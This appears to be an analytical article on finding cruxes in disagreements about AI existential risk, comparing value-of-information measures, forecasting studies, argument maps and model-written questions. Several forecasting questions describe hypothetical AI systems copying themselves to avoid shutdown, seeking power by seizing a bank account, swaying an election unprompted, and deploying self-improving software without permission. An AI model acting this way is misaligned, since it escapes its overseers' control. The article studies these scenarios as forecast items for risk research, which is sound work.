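The choice of scale can change which of two questions appears to matter more. The table below shows scores for the two earlier examples, each a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". The worried forecaster's estimate is 25% now and would move to 6.2% after a "yes" or 29.7% after a "no". The doubtful forecaster's estimate is 1% now and would move to 3.37% after a "yes" or 0.41% after a "no".

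| | Worried forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| POM | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The worried forecaster's question scores about eight times as high in percentage points and more than five times as high by VOI, but only about half as high by POM. The best scale depends on the purpose. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophe should use percentage points, because they translate directly into expected deaths. Someone who wants to know what a skeptic is unsure about will learn more from POM.

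Rare shocks also count for more, relative to ordinary questions, on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand power-grid lockout was worth about a tenth as much to the doubtful forecaster as the question in the table. On the logarithmic scale, its VOI is 0.0007, nearly a third of that question's.

The logarithmic measure behind VOD is least convincing for probabilities very close to zero. One skeptic in the study started at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. By this measure, that skeptic's disagreement with someone at 25% is more than three times as large as that of a skeptic at 0.1%. Few people can intuitively tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-million chance, yet moving from one in a million to one in a billion raises the disagreement by half. An offhand answer can therefore have a large effect on a pair's score.

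### Medians and missing combinations

Rosenberg and colleagues summarise each group by medians and calculate each median separately, so a row of their tables may not match any one person's forecasts. On whether China and Taiwan will be in armed conflict by 2030, the concerned group's median for U is 22% after a "yes" and 10% after a "no", both below the group's starting median of 25%. One person couldn't consistently hold all three forecasts, because they would then expect to become less worried whatever happened.

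Rosenberg and colleagues warn that a question's median VOI and median POM can also come from different people. For the replication question, the skeptics' median VOI is 0.00000076 and their median POM is 0.90%. If both scores came from one person, that person's probability for U would be about 0.0016%, which is about one-sixtieth of the group's actual median.

Medians can also hide a minority. If six of 11 people wouldn't change their forecasts at all, a question's median VOI is zero, however much the other five would change theirs. To see how much the rankings depended on chance, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the same participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. Only a few questions reliably ranked high.

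Nobody in the study gave forecasts conditional on several events at once, so the scores can't be added up. Two questions may carry the same information. The study asked about replication twice, in slightly different words, and adding both scores would count one answer twice. Two questions may also resolve more uncertainty together than the sum of their scores. Suppose catastrophe happens only if two independent safeguards both fail, each with a 50% chance. Learning what happened to one safeguard would resolve 38% of the uncertainty, but learning about both would resolve all of it, not just 76%.

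How much two questions overlap also varies from person to person. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of Arjun and Bernice, who consider how governments would perform in two different crises. Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so he can learn most of what he wants to know about one crisis from an answer about the other. Bernice thinks the two depend on different things, so she needs both answers. They could give identical forecasts on each question and still learn very different amounts from the two answers.

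This gap in the data limits any claim about how much of the disagreement the 37 questions explain. Knowing that one question is worth 5% to a pair of forecasters isn't enough to tell whether 20 such questions would bring them into agreement. Participants might react much more strongly to a run of surprises than to any single one.

### Counterpart credences

VOI depends on a person's own P(C), so it measures how much they expect to learn, which may differ greatly from how much they actually learn. Someone who is wrongly sure that an event won't happen will give a low score to the question whose answer will surprise them most. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore propose a further measure, counterpart credences, which combines a person's own conditional forecasts with the other side's P(C).

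By his own forecasts, Daniel's VOI for the question about the AI-run company is 0.0028. If Ruth's P(C) of 50% replaces his 10%, it quadruples to 0.0111. Ruth's own VOI rises only from 0.0105 to 0.0110 when Daniel's P(C) replaces hers. Ruth therefore expects the answer to surprise Daniel much more than he expects it to, while Daniel expects it to surprise Ruth about as much as she does.

Such differences can change the rankings a great deal. Using the concerned group's P(C) moves the replication question from eighth to second place among the skeptics' questions and raises its median score about 120-fold. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the two sides could bet on these differences, with one side wagering that the other will be more surprised than it expects to be.

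The new score measures surprise and lacks the simple interpretation of VOI. If Daniel accepted a 50% chance of C, his conditional forecasts would imply a 3% chance of U, not 1%. The calculation still compares his updated estimates with 1%, so it combines probabilities that nobody could consistently hold at once. The score is useful for finding questions whose answers could surprise one side, but it can't show which side has the better estimate of P(C).

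### Is one probability enough?

All of these measures start from a single probability for U, but many participants had little confidence in theirs and often called their forecasts extremely speculative. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability is a poor way to express such deep ignorance. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on a branch of mathematics called Dempster-Shafer theory.

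Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of a star on the next roll is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But the evidence guarantees only one star among the six sides, so your Belief in a star, a technical term for the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Only two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility of a star, which is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If you had seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number.

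For AI, Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two. The concerned group's 25% could then mean two very different things to a policymaker. It could stand for (0.25, 0.75, 0), the view of someone who knows the odds and finds catastrophe mostly implausible, or for (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), the view of someone who has almost no evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out.

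The skeptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differ 250-fold. With (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) for the skeptics and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) for the concerned group, the probabilities are 0.1% and 25%, but Belief is 0.0005 for both. The groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know, so to find cruxes they would have to ask what would count as evidence of safety. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and thinks, from the reasons the groups gave, that their Beliefs probably do differ.

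A defender of probabilities can answer that a person's ignorance shows in how far new information would move their estimate. You would put the chance of a star at 1/3 both for Lohn's die and for a die whose six sides you have all seen, two of them with stars. Looking again at the fully seen die can't change your estimate. If you think each hidden side of Lohn's die has a one-in-three chance of a star, looking at one will raise your estimate to 44% if it has a star and lower it to 28% if it doesn't. The VOI of looking is therefore zero for the fully seen die and positive for Lohn's. Lohn is right that a 25% estimate alone conceals how much a person knows, but adding conditional forecasts reveals much more of it.

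Lohn's method also has difficulties, several of which Lohn acknowledges. The results depend heavily on how an analyst interprets and combines the experts' estimates. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If the analyst treats it as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, combined Belief falls to 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst applies. The method of converting the results to a probability is also a convention. An analyst who split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would convert (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) to about 50%, twice what Lohn's formula gives.

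The three numbers are also not obviously easier to estimate than one. Lohn describes Belief and Plausibility as further "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and accepts that they may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn mainly argues that Belief and Plausibility help people think and communicate more clearly about risk.

The objection still has some force, because conditional forecasts capture only the ignorance that someone has turned into a question. A participant might expect to learn a lot by 2030 from events that are not on the list of 37, and the scores would not reflect that. Lohn's advice is also easy to follow, since participants would still be asked for the probability, with two added questions about how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and against it. Lohn reports that Rosenberg and colleagues have since written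 that future work should give more weight to alternative frameworks, including this one.

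## Which questions for 2030 mattered to each side

Of the 37 questions that Rosenberg and colleagues ranked, 36 were about events by 2030. The median member of each group valued every one of those 36 at less than 2.5% of the maximum. The concerned group expected to learn most from whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried, and the skeptics from whether superforecasters would become more worried.

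### The top-ranked questions

The table shows the concerned group's top four questions, then the skeptics' top three, ranked by median VOI. The columns headed "U if yes / no" give each group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe given each answer. Each figure in the table is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: U if yes / no | Concerned: POM | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: U if yes / no | Skeptics: POM |
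|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.00% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Replication question | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Agreed solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
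| Lethal technologies | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0.00% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |
| AI sways an election | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 0.03% |

The replication question is whether METR will find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The table leaves out the question about very fast economic growth, which scored 8.93% for the concerned group, because that question runs to 2070.

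The other labels also stand for specific conditions. The first question resolves "yes" if at least three of five named researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) say that their probability of existential catastrophe has halved. The solution to alignment need only be theoretical, but experts chosen by the concerned group must judge that most people who have thought carefully about it agree that it should work.

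The war question requires two of the United States, China, the EU and Russia to officially declare war on each other and remain at war for at least a year. The concerned group may have thought that such a war would end cooperation on safety and push governments to deploy AI hastily, but forecasters didn't give detailed explanations for their ten-minute forecasts. The group gave an armed conflict between China and Taiwan a 30% chance, but that question scored only 0.04%.

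The skeptics' first question is whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament will put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, up from 0.38%. The second is whether a panel of the 20 most accurate superforecasters will give at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The third is whether an AI will have changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election without a human directing it.

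When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the groups at random to test the rankings, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the concerned group's list in almost every sample. The question about superforecasters ranked above each competing question in about three-quarters of the skeptics' samples, but much of the rest of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

### Why the lists barely overlap

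The concerned group's list of questions is mostly about alignment. An agreed solution to alignment would lower the group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 2%. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but the skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe would be 0.10% with or without it. Many skeptics already expected people to keep AI under control.

Each group was most unsure about a step that the other considered more or less settled. The skeptics doubted that AI could easily kill everyone or would seek power by default, so they expected to learn from progress in lethal technology and from real cases of AI acting against people's wishes. Their fourth question was whether developers would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as taking control of a bank account. Lethal technology made no difference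 to the concerned group's median. Its members may have assumed that a sufficiently capable AI would find a way to kill people anyway.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one group's uncertainties would do little to persuade the other. This is probably a little too strong, because how much the two groups' lists overlap depends on the measure. By POM, the replication question ranks second for the skeptics and would be among the concerned group's top five. The concerned group's score of zero for the lethal technologies question is also unreliable, since that question was about as informative as many others in the redrawn samples.

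### Whose change of mind counts

Both groups' best questions were about people who reason much as they do. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply copy their peers. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would convince you too. You would learn much less if people whose reasoning you think is flawed changed their minds. Gus, a skeptic (names are aliases), wrote of the alignment researchers, "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating".

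The distrust was stronger among the skeptics. Of the nine skeptics whose forecasts on the alignment researchers were included, seven wouldn't change their estimates and two would become less worried. The concerned group would give some weight to the superforecasters, with a median POM of 0.43%.

However, the two questions aren't equivalent, because doubtful people multiplying their estimate by 13 would surprise almost anyone, while worried people becoming less worried would only confirm what the skeptics already believe. The skeptics' estimate of 0.1% also has little room to fall. A fairer test of the skeptics' trust would have been to ask how they would respond if alignment researchers became much more worried.

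Even the skeptics' trust in superforecasters appears limited. Their median would rise to only 1% if the median superforecaster were at 5% or above. The weighted-average rule explains part of this, since it caps a typical skeptic's estimate at 2%. The cap may also be why four of the 13 forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues dropped were about this question, more than about any other.

Questions about other people's opinions have an advantage in this kind of ranking because almost anything that happens by 2030 could affect the answer. That also means they are not much help in deciding what to watch for. Learning that would require asking the alignment researchers and the superforecasters for their own cruxes.

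### Questions worth nothing to either side

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median person in both groups:

- The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.
- The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment.
- AI systems, working alone, write five review articles in reasonably prominent journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten.
- The share of Democrats who see AI as a top political priority is at least twice the share of Republicans, or the reverse.
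- At least four peer-reviewed papers show AI models in different fields pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources.
- At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complexity researchers agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals.

A score of zero can mean that the subject is irrelevant or that the question is a poor test of it. The two questions about instrumental convergence are the clearest cases of poor wording. Both groups thought the idea important, and related questions, such as the replication question, scored fairly well. But one concerned participant thought the four papers would be easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show the effect. Another participant called their own forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so much on who would judge the papers.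 Neither group had any special reason to trust the experts on the panel about AI.

The question about 4% economic growth failed for two reasons. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and one thought that large gains from AI could be either a good or a bad sign. Many also thought 4% growth would not be very surprising, and one pointed out that the US economy had grown faster than that during the internet boom of the late 1990s. The threshold mattered, since the concerned group learned more from the question about 15% growth than from any other.

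The testing question is probably closer to being truly irrelevant. The groups disagreed widely about whether it would happen, with a median of 80% among the concerned participants and 10% among the skeptics, but the median participant in each group would not change their estimate of U on learning the answer. The wording may still have played some part, because it didn't specify how strict the tests had to be, and a question about a broader package of rules did matter a little to the concerned group. That question, whether the United States would adopt at least four of 12 policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser had published through Open Philanthropy, had a POM of 0.40%.

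The other two questions are harder to classify. The one about articles and apps depended on two rather arbitrary achievements both happening. A simpler question, whether AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, scored 0.48% for the concerned group and zero for the skeptics. Progress of this kind gets a lot of attention, but even the better-worded questions about it were weak cruxes.

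### Answers that would narrow or widen the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The replication question scored highest, removing 5.35% of the median pair's disagreement in its one-hour version and 5.69% in its ten-minute version. One of these two versions had the highest VOD for 49 pairs, and no other question ranked first for more than seven.

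The question with the second-highest VOD was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone would see this as a bad sign, because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself. The concerned group's median would rise to 32% if it happened and fall to 23% if it didn't. Both groups thought it unlikely, so most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried when it doesn't happen. The question removes only 1.43% of the median pair's disagreement.

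The question that mattered most to the concerned group, whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, was also the strongest divergent crux. The median pair for this question is Riley, who is concerned, and Claire, a skeptic.

| | Riley | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 30% | 0.0000001% |
| P(C) | 20% | 1% |
| P(U given C) | 15% | 0.0000001% |
| P(U given not C) | 33.75% | 0.0000001% |

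If the researchers change their minds, the gap between Riley and Claire will halve, from 30 percentage points to 15. If they don't, it will grow to nearly 34 points. Pooling the odds of 20% and 1% gives a 4.8% chance that the researchers will change their minds, so the expected gap is 0.048 × 15 + 0.952 × 33.75, or about 32.9 points. On the logarithmic scale, Riley and Claire's disagreement grows by 10.33%.

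Almost all of this growth comes from the pooling. If Claire accepted Riley's 20%, the expected gap would stay at 30 points, and the disagreement on the logarithmic scale would grow by only 0.3%. The 10% therefore depends on Riley being far too optimistic about the researchers changing their minds. If Riley's 20% is right, the question will hardly affect their disagreement on average.

Claire's extreme estimate makes little difference to the result. The only skeptic who started at 0.0000001%, apparently Claire, later said the figure was a typo and changed it to 0.0001%. With the corrected figure, the disagreement would still grow by about 10.8%.

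Among the other questions for 2030, the one about a package of AI policies would push the median pair furthest apart, by 7.10%. Every concerned participant would be less worried if the United States adopted the package. The concerned group's median probability of adoption was 65%, and the skeptics' was 15%. Pooling the two sides' forecasts gives a probability well below what the concerned group expected, so the calculation puts more weight on the package not being adopted, which would leave that group more worried.

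### Red flags and green flags

Some unlikely events would change people's estimates far more than their value of information (VOI) suggests. The skeptics' largest red flag was a pair of escalating disasters. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would have to kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion of damage. Two cyberattacks could meet these conditions without killing anyone. The skeptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% after both disasters, but they gave the pair only about a 0.25% chance of happening.

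Another event that would worry the skeptics is an AI swaying an election on its own initiative. It would raise their median forecast of catastrophe to 1%, though another passage in the study gives 1.5%. Either event would count against their view that AI is unlikely to do serious harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger.

The events that would lower the skeptics' forecast had much weaker effects. If global corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, their median forecast would halve from 0.1% to 0.05%. An enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a slowdown would mainly reassure them that it won't do so before 2100.

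Rosenberg and colleagues identify one red flag for the concerned group, a war between major powers, which would raise the group's median estimate to 40%. The escalating disasters also looked like a red flag in the ten-minute forecasts, where a "yes" raised the median to 37%. But when participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median after a "yes" was 17%, which made it a green flag.

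The cause of this reversal is unclear. Participants may have decided on reflection that disasters short of extinction would frighten governments into acting. The question also changed slightly, because the longer version included notes on what counted as damage and as an event caused by AI. Opinions also varied widely, with one concerned participant giving 90% after a "yes" and another giving 6%, so the median describes the group poorly. Whatever the cause, the reversal is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of the ten-minute forecasts.

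Several possible events by 2030 would greatly lower the concerned group's median forecast of AI catastrophe. An agreed solution to alignment would lower it to 2%, though this may partly reflect trust in the experts who would judge the solution. A language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and still performs well on other tasks would lower it to 8%. The question required theoretical reasons for confidence as well as successful tests. Several participants said that meeting this condition would show a much better understanding of how such models work, so the drop had little to do with violent text itself. Neither event would change the skeptics' median.

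### How much one question can settle

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single question for 2030 could explain about 5 to 10% of the disagreement. This range mixes two measures. The 5% comes from VOD, where the replication question would reduce the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The 10% comes from VOI, where the median POM is 5.29% for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics when each participant's own best question is used instead of the group's.

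The better estimate for the disagreement is 5 to 6%, since the VOI figures don't measure it. Those figures are probably also too high, because choosing each person's highest score from 36 mostly hurried forecasts favours scores that are high by mistake.

Some pairs could expect a question to remove much more of their disagreement. Pascal, who is concerned, puts U at 9%, and Ash, a skeptic, puts it at 0.1%. Pascal gives a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI will, without being asked, write software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. Ash gives this 10%. Learning the answer would remove 21.7% of their disagreement in expectation. As with Riley and Claire, much of the effect depends on whose forecast of the event is right. If Ash accepted Pascal's 75%, the figure would be only about 3%.

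Rosenberg and colleagues offer four possible reasons why the questions explain so little of the disagreement. One is that 2030 is too early to learn much about 2100. The growth question's high score gives this some support, because its deadline is 2070, but that question would also increase the disagreement between the median pair.

Another explanation is that people with very low estimates can't expect to raise them much. This accounts for why the skeptics wouldn't move far towards the concerned group, but the concerned group could still move towards the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which one question removes 99% of the disagreement between someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 40%, but the real participants had no such question. Both people in the example think catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms the economy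 by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, so they disagree almost entirely about whether it will.

The two groups may also have imagined different events when they read the same words. More precise questions would reduce this problem without removing it.

Finally, the study may have missed the best questions. This is quite plausible, since the team had to turn ideas into forecasting questions quickly and at least two of the six worthless questions failed because of their wording. Rosenberg and colleagues have invited readers to propose better cruxes and have published a calculator for scoring them.

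## Other ways of finding cruxes: expert trees, argument maps and language models

Rosenberg and colleagues collected their questions from eight weeks of conversation between people who disagreed, and may have missed better ones. Other researchers have interviewed experts one at a time, drawn diagrams of published arguments, searched recorded interviews for contradictions, or asked language models to propose cruxes.

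### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a diagram of dated events that lead to an ultimate question, with a probability on each branch. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used such trees to interview three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Their ultimate question, whether AI will reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, was narrower than the one in the 2023 study.

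Each interview took about an hour. The expert gave a probability of extinction, then named events by 2030 that would raise it and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The expert chose one of these events, gave a new probability of extinction supposing it had happened, and then did the same for 2050 and 2070. Those dates worked poorly for experts who expected very fast progress, so the interviewers began to let experts choose their own. A separate team then turned the experts' suggestions into 75 precise forecasting questions, adjusting thresholds where the answer would otherwise have been almost certain.

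Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The team chose 11 questions, partly based on these quick forecasts, for a longer survey that allotted about 20 minutes per question, and later added two more. Eleven experts, all more worried than the superforecasters, each answered a few questions chosen at random. The table shows some of the results as a percentage of the maximum VOI.

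| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
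| By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible at low cost | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |

One person can have a large effect on these scores because they are means, whereas the 2023 study mostly reported medians. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5% of the maximum.

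The experts expected to learn much more from later events. Their average score was 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070 and 0.63% for questions about 2030. This supports the suggestion that the 2023 study found only weak cruxes because 2030 is too early. But the superforecasters' averages were 1.5% for the later questions and 1.2% for the 2030 questions, so a later deadline would not obviously produce stronger cruxes for the skeptics.

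The last question in the table would also move the two groups in opposite directions. If no capable, aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts' estimates of extinction would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters imagined a world without very capable AI. The experts presumably imagined a world with capable but unaligned AI.

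### A branch with numbers

McCaslin and colleagues also collected forecasts conditional on several events at once, which the 2023 study did not do. They asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events: the deaths, the loss of access to money and voting, the power-seeking AI and the pathogens.

On one branch, experts judge the pathogens feasible by 2030, and AI then kills over a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The superforecasters gave this pair of events a 2.82% chance. Their average estimate of extinction was 0.94%, and it would rise to 6.21% if both events happened. The weighted-average rule gives the estimate if they don't both happen:

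(0.94% − 0.0282 × 6.21%) / 0.9718 = 0.79%

For someone who held exactly these averages, learning whether both events had happened would score about 3.7% of the maximum.

If all four events happened, the superforecasters' average would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, a 10.7-fold increase, but would still be below the experts' current average of 16.8%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%. The superforecasters' current average depends heavily on one of the seven, whose forecast had risen from 1% to 4.2% since the main survey.

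### How good the tree questions were

For comparison, the superforecasters also judged ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions for 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones, or about six times as high without the one answer that scored 25%. The interview questions for later dates scored eleven times as high, but with so few forecasters this difference could easily be due to chance.

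The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody wrote those questions to predict extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter designed to find informative ones. To check the filter, the team included two questions picked at random from those ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.02% and 0.26% among the superforecasters, no better than the popular questions, which scored between zero and 0.28%. Much of the interview questions' advantage may therefore come from writing 75 questions and keeping the best.

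The filter also wrongly rejected the question about AI killing a million people, which scored highest with the superforecasters once the team brought it back. To save the experts' time, the team had asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views to rank the questions on their behalf. Among the 2030 questions, those the colleagues ranked higher tended to get lower scores from the experts themselves. The 62 questions that never reached the longer survey may include better cruxes.

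Finding them would take a lot of work, since the method needs interviews, question writers and hours of forecasting. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to judge questions afterwards. The trees also aren't independent evidence about what the two sides care about, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 study and the experts came from its list of candidates.

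A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts would be nearly twice as worried about extinction after AI systems had cut people off from their money and votes, when the event might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that such an event might be hard to reverse or might not provoke a useful response, whereas many of the same experts had expected deadly disasters to make the world safer. Because different warning shots can move forecasts in opposite directions, "warning shot" is too broad a category to be a crux.

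### Argument maps

An argument map starts from published arguments instead of interviews. In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed disputed claims about advanced AI, with arrows between claims that bear on each other. The claims include whether advanced AI will act like a single agent with goals, whether its abilities will jump suddenly, and whether a system can develop goals in training that its makers didn't intend. Two researchers can use the map to find the first claim they disagree on.

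The map has no probabilities, so it can't show how much each claim matters. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project used a literature review and discussions with experts to extend the map into a larger model. The project built the model in software that accepts probability estimates, but its 2022 summary report mainly describes the model's structure and leaves most of the work of collecting estimates for later.

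A small invented example shows what probabilities add to an argument map. Suppose catastrophe requires three things: AI acts like an agent, alignment fails, and nobody can repair the failure. Anna gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 10% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Ben gives them 80%, 80% and 50%.

- Anna's estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4%.
- Ben's estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32%.
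- If both learned that alignment would fail, both would be at 40%.

Anna and Ben disagree only about the second step. A map without numbers would show the same three boxes for both of them, so readers couldn't tell from it that the first and third steps, however important to the argument, are not part of the dispute.

Maps of this kind have two weaknesses that trees avoid. Many of their claims have no date and no agreed test, so nobody can tell when a claim like "AI acts like an agent" has come true. The person who draws the map also decides which steps catastrophe requires. A worried person might draw a map in which survival requires three things to go right, and a skeptic might agree with every arrow but reject the layout.

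### Mining a public debate

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for cruxes in existing interviews. They took 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with many AI researchers and executives, and used language models to break what each guest said about AI risk into conclusions and premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third merged their answers. The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated, and about three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one.

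On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared almost every possible pair of an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion, over 9,000 pairs, and classified 82% as contradictory. For each contradictory pair, they looked for conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. The table compares the types of premise that guests used with the types that caused root disagreements.

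| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder concerns definitions. Guests disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and far less about present facts or what is good.

In their interviews, for example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a large population of well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

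Koçak and colleagues sum up the causal dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something that people design and can therefore control. Six of their arguments rest on the claim that AI, unlike animals, did not evolve and so lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Pessimists tend to see AI as a process whose abilities and failures its makers cannot fully foresee. Their most common argument, made by 12 guests, is that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that leave no place for humans.

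Values play a small role partly because of the topic. Whether AI will destroy humanity is a question about what will happen, and almost nobody on the podcast welcomes the prospect. The method can detect disputes about values where they exist. In the debate about AI companions, value judgements made up a third of disagreements, although this was not reliably higher than their share of the premises. Values might matter more in debates about existential risk if the question were how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

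The method also can't show which disagreements matter most to the people who hold them, because it counts arguments but collects no probabilities. A guest may repeat that no path to superintelligence is in sight and still be worried, or unworried, for another reason. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models appear to summarise well. However, the researchers matched the two sides' causal arguments by hand, so "design against emergence" is partly their own interpretation. LeCun and Yampolskiy also never got to answer each other, and some of their differences might have disappeared if they had.

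Koçak and colleagues expect research and critical tests to narrow causal disagreements. This is plausible for some of them, such as whether AI systems develop drives that nobody designed. But no one can safely test whether the world would recover from losing control of a superintelligent AI.

### Language models as question writers

Language models could write candidate cruxes far more cheaply than a team of interviewers. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how good these would be, using 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. A model received one of these questions and up to ten news articles, then wrote one new question that should be settled within a window of at most 30 days. Another model determined when and how the new question was settled. The score was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in bits, between the original question's average market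 price in the 24 hours before the new question was settled and its average price in the 24 hours after.

The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. Prices move all the time, so even a randomly chosen moment scored 0.007, and the other five models did not reliably beat that. Choosing the moment of the largest price move in hindsight would have scored 0.129. For a question that starts at 50%, the best model's score is equivalent to a move to about 57%, compared with 55% for the random choice and 71% for hindsight.

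One question was whether, by the end of 2025, thieves would return any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre that October. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect. When they arrested two suspects, the market probability rose from about 24% to 43%, and this question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated a question about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had reacted, so this question scored only 0.002 bits. As in the 2023 study, a small difference in wording made a question on a good subject almost uninformative.

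High scores usually reflected real usefulness. Three other models forecast the original events more accurately when Dai and colleagues told them the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions. Scores also closely tracked the models' general ability. The newest models would probably score higher, but Dai and colleagues couldn't test them fairly because the events had already happened and those models may have learned the outcomes in training.

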